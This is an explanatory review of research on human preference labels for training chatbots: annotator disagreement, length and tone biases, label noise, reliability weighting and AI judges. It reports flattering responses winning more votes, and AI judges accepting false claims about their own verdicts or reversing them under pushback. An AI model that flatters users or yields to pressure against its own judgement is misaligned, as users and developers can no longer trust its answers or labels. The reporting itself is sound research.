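For a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response gave 356 words of factors to consider, and the other answered in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another prompt was only "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One response described itself in character and the other imitated the database's command line, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

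Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and nearly any two responses differ in length or format. An annotator who clicked at random on the necklace question could have left the same record as one who dislikes long answers. Their own labels were also only moderately consistent, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Still, the study does show that a reasonable person could have picked either response in many of these pairs, so a dissenting label isn't necessarily a mistake.

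### Five sources of trouble and their remedies

Harvey and colleagues conducted interviews and reviewed 132 publications, and identified five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. All five can put a wrong or disputed label in the dataset, but they need different remedies.

Annotators make an error when they don't follow the instructions. For example, an annotator told to check facts might still choose a response that names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's current president because it is short and confident. The developer can give annotators feedback, retrain them or remove the careless ones.

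Retraining annotators won't help if their instructions are ambiguous. If they are asked to pick the "better" response to a question about mixing cleaning products, one may choose the full answer and another the cautious one, and both will have followed the instructions. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for a single overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. With separate questions, the developer, rather than each annotator, decides how much weight to give safety, and can make that decision openly.

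Impossibility means that the material lacks the information annotators need to choose between responses. No one can tell from the database prompt, for example, what the user wanted. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* saw two responses but not the long record of the agent's earlier actions, which must have made some omissions hard to spot. In such cases, a developer can show annotators more of the context or drop the pair. A rule such as "prefer the response that stays in character" would make the labels agree, but wouldn't show what the user meant.

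In subjective cases, the annotator understands the task and has all the information, but the answer depends on personal values or tastes. The necklace question may be an example. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions and answer categories, as they do for ambiguity. But an instruction to prefer short answers would raise agreement by replacing the annotators' tastes with the developer's. If the purpose is to learn what different people want, it is better to keep each person's label and record who gave it.

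The last source is an annotator who is unsuited to the task, even if their answer is sensible. If someone pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its choice, the label is not evidence of a human preference, even if a human would have made the same choice. The remedy is to screen out such annotators. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines prohibited annotators from using AI tools for this work but encouraged them to search the internet.

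Developers can do harm if they don't find out why annotators disagree. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were ambiguous, the next group of annotators will disagree just as much.

Harvey and colleagues recommend looking for the source of a disagreement by adding a "cannot annotate" option, which exposes items that can't be annotated, and by repeating questions, which should help separate ambiguity from subjectivity. Repetition may not be enough on its own, since a person can read an ambiguous question the same way every time.

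### Noise or information?

Many developers treat disagreement as noise around a correct answer and reduce it by taking a majority vote. Some evidence supports this view. When OpenAI's researchers discussed their comparisons of summaries, they agreed about 95% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% without discussion. Presumably some had overlooked something a colleague pointed out, though discussion can also lead people to agree without being convinced.

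The InstructGPT researchers split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as they did for the groups they were trained on (72.4%). This suggests that a reward model learns something that annotators share, but it doesn't rule out lasting differences between people. If 20% of the contractors in every group disliked long answers, a model trained on four groups would predict the remaining group just as well, even if it always mispredicted that minority's choices.

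On the other view, disagreement is information about what different people value. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues designed *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* around this idea. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, encouraged them to raise controversial subjects, and gave them no definition of a good response. Participants also rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely in both directions. However, these general ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people gave for preferring particular responses.

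Treating real disagreement as noise can produce models that fail to reflect it. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Similarly, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people diverged and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict a spread of scores for each response as well as an average. It predicted people's choices as well as a standard model did. Given one strongly divided pair and one other pair from MultiPref, it identified the divided one 61.5% of the time, which is better than the standard model's 45.8% but not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

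Annotators disagree about some pairs because their preferences are weak and about others because their tastes differ, so a developer has to investigate particular cases. Suppose annotators choose a short answer about necklaces over a long one 70% of the time. Two different people will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If every annotator has the same 70% chance of choosing the short answer, each will also match their own earlier choice 58% of the time when asked again. If 70% always want the short answer and 30% always want the long one, each will make the same choice every time. Real annotators probably fall between these extremes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, ten people who compared chatbot responses again after three days preferred the same one 68.0% of the time.

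People's choices on other pairs can help explain their stable answers. If the people who chose the short necklace answer also choose short answers about recipes and travel, they probably prefer brevity. Their choices might also be related to their background. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) tested for this in judgements of offensive text by comparing agreement within and between political and gender groups. When the researchers removed raters whom a standard method had flagged as low-quality, some differences stopped being statistically significant and others became significant. A developer who filters out such raters first may therefore reach different conclusions about who disagrees with whom.

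The developer can also change what annotators know. If those who liked the long answer switch after learning that it contains a false claim, their first choice was a mistake. If nearly everyone switches to the short answer after learning that the user was standing in a shop, the prompt lacked a necessary fact. If the split remains after both changes and people keep to their sides, collecting more labels won't produce one answer that suits everybody. The developer must then favour one group or build a chatbot that asks users how much detail they want.

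## What sways a comparison without being named as a reason?

Length, layout, tone and flattery can all shift people's choices between AI responses, though annotators may not mention any of them. Researchers find such influences by changing a response and checking whether people choose differently, or by looking for features that winning responses share. Some of the influence may begin with what annotators read and skip.

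### What annotators read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what annotators read by blurring the text on the screen, so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online research. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset.

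People re-read something in 54% of trials. In 38% of trials they re-read the response they eventually chose, and in 25% they re-read the rejected one. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, perhaps to confirm the choice. Re-reading the favourite can reveal a mistake in it, but not a merit the annotator missed in the other response.

Many annotators decided before they finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. A false claim in the last paragraph is therefore probably easier to miss than the same claim in the first. The side on which a response appeared made no detectable difference, unlike the position of the stockings.

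Annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read some of the text. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, and they read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). These are correlations, and a difficult pair could make people both hesitate and disagree, so telling annotators to re-read wouldn't necessarily make them agree.

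People who agreed had read about as much of the text as people who disagreed. Skipping could still be harmful, since people can agree because they missed the same error. Reading with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, as some participants complained, so annotators may skip more or less in their normal work.

### Do longer responses win?

Longer responses often win, but they are often better too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and quality. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of intended quality, and 51 lawyers compared them in pairs, choosing the higher-level response 66.9% of the time. The higher-level responses also tended to be longer, so the researchers generated new versions of the lower-level ones to reverse which response in each pair was longer. Returning lawyers judged 300 of these new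 pairs. About 66% of the higher-level responses' original advantage over chance was associated with length.

This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better response as much as being shorter hurts it. Suppose the better response won 70% of the original pairs but only 44% once it was the shorter one. It would then win 57%, the midpoint, if length favoured neither side. Length would therefore account for 13 of the original 20 percentage points above 50%, or 65% of that margin.

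Yang and colleagues warn against treating this whole effect as bias. Good legal work needs space to cover unusual cases and competing arguments, so lengthening a worse response may also add substance.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) reports the opposite result for length. People talk to two anonymous chatbots about anything they like and then say which was better. The data include 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from a pool of 23,707 people in Britain and the United States. An AI judge scored the conversations for various features, and Prolific calculated how much each one raised or lowered the odds of winning. The table converts each effect into the chance that a response wins if it is one standard deviation ahead on that feature and otherwise evenly matched.

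| The response is ahead on | All votes pooled | Allowing for how strong each model is |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 60% | 56% |
| Flattery | 57% | 53% |
| Verbosity | 48% | 49% |

Both studies may be right about length. The lawyers compared legal documents, while Prolific's participants had to read everything in a live conversation, and some complained about walls of text. A verbosity score also differs from a word count. If a response is long because it is complete, some of the benefit will appear in the table under achieving the user's goal.

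Even a slight preference for length can matter in training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones on average. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. It also cites an experiment in which two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length more than doubled the models' failures on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

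### Confidence and flattery

The clearest experiment on tone is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers told language models to answer either assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

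| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers found an error in | Researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found errors in cautious responses three times as often as in assertive ones, although the cautious responses had only about half as many. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious responses had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few probably did so thoroughly.

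The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked at most about 60 responses per tone, and did so for their own experiment. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be explained by the sample. Assertive responses also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, though people may find good responses more assertive.

Prolific's data suggest that confidence still helps a response win, at least slightly. When two responses were otherwise even, the one whose confidence better matched its evidence won about 48% of the time. This doesn't show that the effect has shrunk since the 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues, which measured missed errors rather than lost comparisons.

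Flattery wins more clearly, but the size of its advantage depends on the calculation. A more flattering response wins 57% of the time in the pooled votes, and 53% after adjusting for the strength of each model. The drop suggests that models that flatter more also tend to be stronger. Prolific attributes it to weak models that happen to flatter, which can't be right, because weak models lose more often and would make flattery look less successful in the pooled votes. The adjusted figure may be too low, since a model that wins by flattering people will count as strong, and adjusting for its strength removes part of the effect of flattery.

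### One impression, several ratings

Asking about each quality separately may not expose such influences. Prolific's participants compared the chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and also picked an overall winner. Prolific then ran a factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that make answers rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variance across the five answers, roughly what you would get if every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.6. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every rating.

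Ratings can correlate without a halo effect, because a capable model may really be better in all four ways. Hosking and colleagues tested for the effect more directly by sometimes showing annotators a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, though they didn't mark them down for repetition or formatting, which are easier to see.

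On a form with several ratings, a high score for accuracy may mostly reflect that the annotator liked the response. A developer who trains a separate reward model on each rating could end up with several nearly identical models. The ratings are most informative when they conflict. In about 17% of the votes that Prolific analysed, at least one of the four ratings went against the person's overall pick, for example when someone chose the chatbot they found more useful but trusted the other more.

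Checking for specific errors can also influence the overall score. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, overall scores followed the listed errors more closely when people had checked for those errors first than when they had never seen the list. A form that asks about accuracy first may therefore make accuracy count for more in the final choice.

Prolific could predict which chatbot a person would pick only about 66% of the time. That figure is on a different scale from the 65% of variance in the five ratings that the largest factor explains, though Prolific suggests the match is probably not a coincidence. Guessing would predict 50% of the picks correctly, while the largest factor would explain about 20% of the variance if the five ratings were unrelated.

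### Finding criteria in the choices themselves

Because people are unreliable judges of their own reasons, researchers can try to infer their criteria from many choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps.

They first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, without using any data on which response won. On average only four features are active per pair, which encourages each feature to stand for a recognisable difference, such as one response using emojis.

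Next, an AI model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference between the responses. Another model gets only this description and decides which response it fits better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers drop the feature if these decisions don't significantly match the feature's values.

Only then do they bring in the labels, using this formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

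Here z is how much more response A has of the feature than response B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The researchers fit α, β and γ to the data. If β is positive, people tend to choose the response with more of the feature even when the lengths are equal.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing most questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results. LMArena is a public website where people vote on anonymous chatbots. The responses in Community Alignment come from a model that the dataset's creators asked to write responses reflecting diverse values.

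| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps, not advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
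| Anthropic's dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |

Few of these preferences are universal. Jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's dataset. A developer who mixes the datasets may train a model on contradictory preferences. Even within Community Alignment, where lists are popular, an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

The method can only find preferences about things that vary. If both responses in every pair used lists, the choices would not show whether people like lists. PRISM collected responses from 21 models, and these responses differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. The responses in Community Alignment differ more in content.

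On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 93% for LMArena to 30% for Anthropic's dataset. In some cases, then, most of what a reward model learns is still unexplained. The features also overlap with the reasons people give. An AI judge matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices to at least one of the pair's four active features. But it also matched 33.3% of them to at least one of four random inactive features, so the standard for a match was loose.

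*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works with written rules from the start. An AI model reads each pair along with its label and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every rule to all the pairs, and the researchers discard rules that get more labels wrong than right or seldom apply. The best rules, usually five, form a "constitution". The final test is how well a model can reproduce the labels using the constitution.

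The method works well when people's preferences are unusual. The researchers made up a dataset that favoured false, useless and rude answers. GPT-3.5 matched none of the dataset's labels without a constitution and 84% with one. On ordinary human labels, GPT-4o matched 73% without a constitution and 68% with one, because its choices already agreed with most of the annotators' preferences and the rules added little. When the researchers reversed these labels, the constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with them from 27% to 66%.

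Findeis and colleagues also looked at 30 choices by PRISM participants from one region, who liked the model Mistral-7B more than most people did. The constitutions suggested that these participants preferred concise answers, and raised the match from 58% to 77%. But the researchers wrote and tested the rules on the same 30 choices, so some of the improvement may come from rules that fit only those choices.

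Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the ten strongest features or rules from each on five datasets. Of the 50 from their own method, 43 significantly predicted choices, while 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI did. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find broader rules and missed LMArena users' dislike of refusals.

### Does a predictive feature explain the choice?

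A feature can predict choices without influencing them. Suppose only one response in each of 100 pairs uses a list, and that response is the more accurate one in 70 pairs. Annotators who care only about accuracy, and always recognise it, will choose the response with the list 70 times. A researcher using either method could then conclude that people like lists.

Something similar probably explains the 34-point penalty on sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, so people were apparently rejecting off-topic responses. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

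Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several quite different constitutions can also fit the same labels equally well. Explaining a choice is especially easy for a person or model that already knows what was chosen. Prolific showed an AI model choices to explain, then turned its explanations into features, such as whether a response cited named sources. It then scored conversations on these features without revealing who had won. Predictions using these scores were 1.4 percentage points worse.

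A better test changes only the feature. The experiments on legal responses and assertive tone tried to do this, but the new legal responses may have differed in more than length, and the cautious responses were also shorter. Formatting is easier to isolate, because a developer can show people the same words with and without bullet points.

A feature that only correlates with people's choices can do as much damage in training as one that causes them, because a reward model learns whatever predicts the labels. One trained on Community Alignment might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Movva and colleagues tested this kind of effect with the LMArena votes against refusals. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%,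 with no clear loss on other tests. The original votes had evidently trained the model to score unsafe answers higher, whatever the voters' reasons.

We don't know whether the voters would defend those choices. Movva and colleagues call the preference misaligned, but some voters may have wanted an uncensored chatbot, and others may have been testing how far it would go. Someone who believed a false answer because it sounded confident would probably take the choice back after learning of the error, while someone who likes bullet points might happily admit that they influenced the choice. The labels look the same in both cases, so a developer who wanted to tell the cases apart would have to show people the pattern in their own choices and ask whether they stand by it. In Movva and colleagues' study, three machine-learning researchers rated the features as clear and helpful, but they weren't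 the people who had made the choices.

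## How precise must the judgements be for a model to learn from them?

Individual judgements can be imprecise. If a third of the labels are wrong but the mistakes are random, a reward model with enough labels can still learn which responses people prefer. But it can't correct a mistake that most annotators share, however many labels it gets. A developer therefore can't judge whether a dataset is good enough from its error rate alone.

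### Why random mistakes cancel out

On the simplest assumptions, the 63% agreement rate in Anthropic's data means each person is right about 75.5% of the time. If three such annotators judge the same pair independently, all three are right 43.0% of the time (0.755³), and exactly two are right 41.9% of the time (3 × 0.755² × 0.245). A developer who takes the majority verdict is therefore right about 85% of the time. With eleven annotators, the majority would be right about 97% of the time.

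Now suppose that a fake web link fools all three annotators on a fifth of the pairs. Each annotator must then be right about 94% of the time on the other pairs to be right 75.5% of the time overall. Taking the majority verdict raises that 94% to 99%, but the majority is still wrong on every pair with a fake link. Overall it is right 79% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 80%.

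Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the averaging happens inside the reward model, which learns from many similar pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give a formula for what random mistakes do to the labels:

share of labels favouring A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

Here p is the share that would favour A without mistakes, and ε is the chance that a mistake reverses a label. If ε is below one half, mistakes move the share towards 50% but never past it. A response that is ahead by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale should win 88% of the time. If mistakes reverse 30% of the labels, it wins 65% of the time, so a model fitted to those labels would still rank it higher but would estimate its lead at about 0.6 points.

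Learning from noisy judgements takes a larger dataset. At an error rate of ε, A's lead in a close pair is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, while the chance variation in the count stays about the same. Detecting the lead equally well therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. The researchers drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free labels. The scaling trend from clean labels persisted, though the results followed it less closely, and the researchers suspect that more labels are needed for the noise to average out.

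Error rates from different experiments aren't always comparable, because an arbitrary label does less damage than a reversed one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on a standard test after training on the original labels, 80.4% after the researchers made a quarter of the labels arbitrary, and 75.7% after they did so to half. An arbitrary choice between two responses is still right half the time, so making half the labels arbitrary does about as much damage as reversing a quarter of them, while reversing half would leave the model nothing to learn.

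### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu measured the damage from wrong labels by reversing a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs. He trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data: DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. He then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

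Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over all pairs. If one model scores the chosen response 3 and the rejected one 1, and a model trained on worse labels scores them 1.2 and 1, both rank the pair correctly, but the margin falls from 2 to 0.2.

According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are reversed, and Gemma's halves at 32.6%. Accuracy fell much less. The table shows the results for DeBERTa, whose accuracy started at about 67%.

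| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs where the model's favourite changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | — |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and randomly reversing labels shrinks the differences between scores without systematically changing their direction. With 10% of labels reversed, the model's preferred response changed in 11% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since two training runs on the same labels can also disagree.

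The smaller margin is a poor measure of harm by itself, although Wu treats it as a loss of signal that ordinary accuracy tests miss. If every difference between scores halved, the ranking would stay the same, and the developer could compensate by halving the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. But rescaling can't undo changes in which response the model scores higher, or a growing reliance on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

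Liu and colleagues point out another weakness of accuracy on held-out pairs. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including responses unlike any in the test set. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses but badly wrong about these.

Wu tested part of this problem with best-of-N, a method in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. A chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The models trained on reversed labels picked responses, and the model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random response, and at 50% they didn't improve at all. Every model still gave its own picks higher scores as N grew.

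Those scores were bound to rise, because the highest of 64 numbers is at least as high as the highest of the first 32, even if the numbers are meaningless. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will therefore see apparent progress whether or not the picks are getting better. But Wu's independent check was itself a reward model, so the test shows how far the picks drifted from what that model scores highly, not whether people would have liked them less.

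The thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6% don't transfer directly to commercial systems. Wu used only one dataset, and he notes that production reward models typically have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more. Gemma's threshold of 32.6% comes from a curve drawn between the results at 30% and 50% of labels reversed, because he trained no model at 40%. It is also higher than the formula for random mistakes would suggest. A model that matched the altered labels exactly would lose half its margin by 25%, so the result must depend partly on how Gemma was trained. The original labels also contain mistakes, which Wu puts at 10% to 15%, while the calculation from 63% agreement gives nearly 25%.

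### Mistakes on close calls

People are more likely to mislabel a pair when the two responses are close, so Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, and the model's favourite changed in 23% of test pairs, about as often as when he reversed 30% at random. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and the favourite changed in 40% of test pairs.

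Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. This can't be the full explanation, because a reversed label on a clear pair conflicts strongly with the model's prediction and should cause a large update in the wrong direction. Wu's test also introduced more error than an undecided annotator would. Wu reversed every label in the group, which consistently teaches the opposite preference, whereas an annotator who can't decide between two responses picks the worse one at most half the time. The random labels in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* were also wrong mostly on close pairs, but never more than half the time on any pair, and the trend held.

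Wu connects this result to his experiment with swapped responses, which didn't measure how often annotators' original choices are wrong. Inconsistent answers can be biased in one direction, though. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores.

In some datasets, people contradict the supposed right answer more than half the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with a programmed reward on two tasks in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases on one task and 55% on the other. The researchers call this noise, but random mistakes alone would produce at most 50% disagreement. The labellers may have been judging something the reward left out, such as how natural the movement looked.

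### Estimating who is reliable

Researchers on noise-robust learning reply that a training method can estimate which labels to trust. One approach gives each annotator an accuracy parameter. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate these parameters while training a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method starts by calculating the chance that each label is correct:

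chance that the label is correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Here a is the annotator's estimated accuracy, and p is the probability that the current model gives to the annotator's choice. If p is 20% and a is 90%, the label has a 69% chance of being correct (0.18/0.26), so the annotator's choice still gets most of the weight in training. If a is only 60%, the chance falls to 27% (0.12/0.44), and the other response gets most of the weight. The method then updates the model using these chances as weights, resets each annotator's estimated accuracy to the average chance that their labels are correct, and repeats both steps.

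Cao and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, whose training data come from 227 annotators. Compared with standard training on the same labels, the method raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a fixed set of responses from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. An AI judge decided the winners.

The method assumes that every pair has one true preference and that the model's initial estimate of it is reasonable. The first assumption is doubtful for MultiPref, where many disagreements are about length or format. If most annotators like detail, the method will treat someone who consistently prefers short answers as inaccurate and give their judgements less weight. The higher win rates don't show how much of the improvement came from discounting careless work and how much from discounting a minority's taste.

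Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested such methods on questions that have a right answer. These methods multiply the difference between two scores by a reliability number for each worker, which is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who reverses every answer. On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, the best of eight methods ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, and the plain Bradley–Terry formula 79.0%. The dataset's creators had already removed poor workers, which left little to gain. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the best method scored 70.0% and the plain formula 68.0%. The benefit was much larger when the researchers added artificial spammers, who made up as much as 44% of the workforce.

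Methods that allow an annotator's reliability to be negative can learn from someone who is always wrong by reversing that person's labels. But as Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, changing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the predicted choices the same. The labels alone can't show which version is right, so the method has to assume that most annotators are reliable. In simulations where this was true, it chose the right direction about 99% of the time. But if most annotators believed confident falsehoods, a careful fact-checker who disagreed with them would seem consistently wrong, and the method could reverse the only correct labels.

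The chance of a mistake also depends on which two responses the annotator is comparing. Xu and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is to the model, and how far apart the model's scores for them are. They assume that annotators have a true preference, which distractions or tampering then distort. This assumption fits a misclick better than a preference formed while answering.

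A vote share alone can't show whether a preference is weak or mistakes are frequent. If response A wins 65% of the votes, people may prefer it slightly and label accurately, or they may prefer it strongly while mistakes reverse 30% of the labels. The same problem appears in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which gives every comparison its own reliability and multiplies it by the strength of the preference, so many combinations of the two give the same product. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that if annotators also differ in what they want, choices between two responses can't reveal the mix of preferences behind them. Identifying that mix takes rankings of at least three responses.

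Estimates of how many labels are wrong have the same problem. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag labels in public datasets as suspicious if they looked unlikely given the rest of the data. It flagged 3.6% of the first HelpSteer dataset, 39% of Anthropic's and 48% of one built from Reddit votes. A sincere but unusual preference also looks unlikely, so the software can flag it too.

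Liu and colleagues add that one reliability number per annotator is too crude, since the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly. They consider it a more basic problem to decide whether to estimate an average preference, one for each group, or one for each person. Correcting for noise can't settle that choice, because the choice determines which labels count as noise.

### Replacing people with AI judges

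Developers can also have AI models choose between responses, which is much cheaper than using people. Wu tested whether this avoids the weakness he had found in people. Fifteen models released in 2024 or 2025 each judged 200 pairs and explained their choices. He then calmly told each model that it had chosen the response it had rejected, and asked it to explain why.

When Wu misstated which response a model had chosen, nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected him, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their earlier explanations, so Wu repeated the test with only their choices on record. Four of the fifteen did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of false claims to 51.7%. In a third version, Wu correctly recalled the model's choice but said that the other response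 was much better and that the model should reconsider. The typical model then gave in 91% of the time.

These failures matter if a person argues with an AI judge. In ordinary labelling, software records the first verdict and nobody objects to it, so the percentages are not error rates for AI labels. Newer studies have measured whether a judge gives the same verdict when asked again, which is more relevant to labelling.

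Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on that pair. Matching the 50-vote majority 95% of the time required 11 votes. The pairs were deliberately close and the order of the responses varied at random, both of which would make verdicts less stable. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used student essays, AI judges' bias towards a position appeared mostly on close pairs.

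*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, including leading models from early 2026, using a setting that minimises randomness. Test–retest reliability averaged 0.94 on a set of human preferences. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3 8B, reached 0.99, but it favoured one position 69% of the time even though every pair appeared in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no such bias. Developers can largely deal with this problem by choosing a less biased judge or by asking in both orders.

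Other biases remain however many times the judgement is repeated. Eleven votes from one model, like eleven from one annotator, measure a single opinion more precisely but don't bring it closer to anyone else's. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 with labels based on correct answers, but only 0.49 with people's preferences. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because people also disagree with each other about preferences. The comparison still suggests that a model can be excellent at judging correctness but much worse at predicting what people like.

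Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users prefer a short answer about necklaces and 30% prefer a long one. An AI judge that always picks the short answer is perfectly consistent, but its labels don't show that 30% of users disagree. A judge that always picks the long answer is just as consistent, even though most users disagree with it. Only the users' own choices can show how far a judge's labels are from their preferences. Liu and colleagues describe recent work that combines many AI labels with a smaller number of careful human ones. The human labels can correct a judge's bias if they come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve.

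## What can written guidelines and rubrics settle?

Human labels can correct an AI judge only if the annotators know what to judge. Developers explain this in written guidelines, which range from one sentence to a long manual. Detailed guidelines can make annotators agree much more often. But no guideline covers every case, and annotators may follow an easy rule instead of making the judgement the developer wanted.

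### One hard pair under three sets of instructions

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have felt tired for weeks and can't concentrate. Response A explains eight possible causes, from poor sleep to diabetes, and how to tell them apart, but slightly overstates how much the symptoms reveal. Response B says tiredness has many causes and recommends seeing a doctor. A is more informative and B is safer.

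Under Anthropic's 2022 instructions, an annotator could defend either choice, because the company let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and collected judgements of harm in a separate task. Someone who values information would pick A, and someone who worries about self-diagnosis would pick B.

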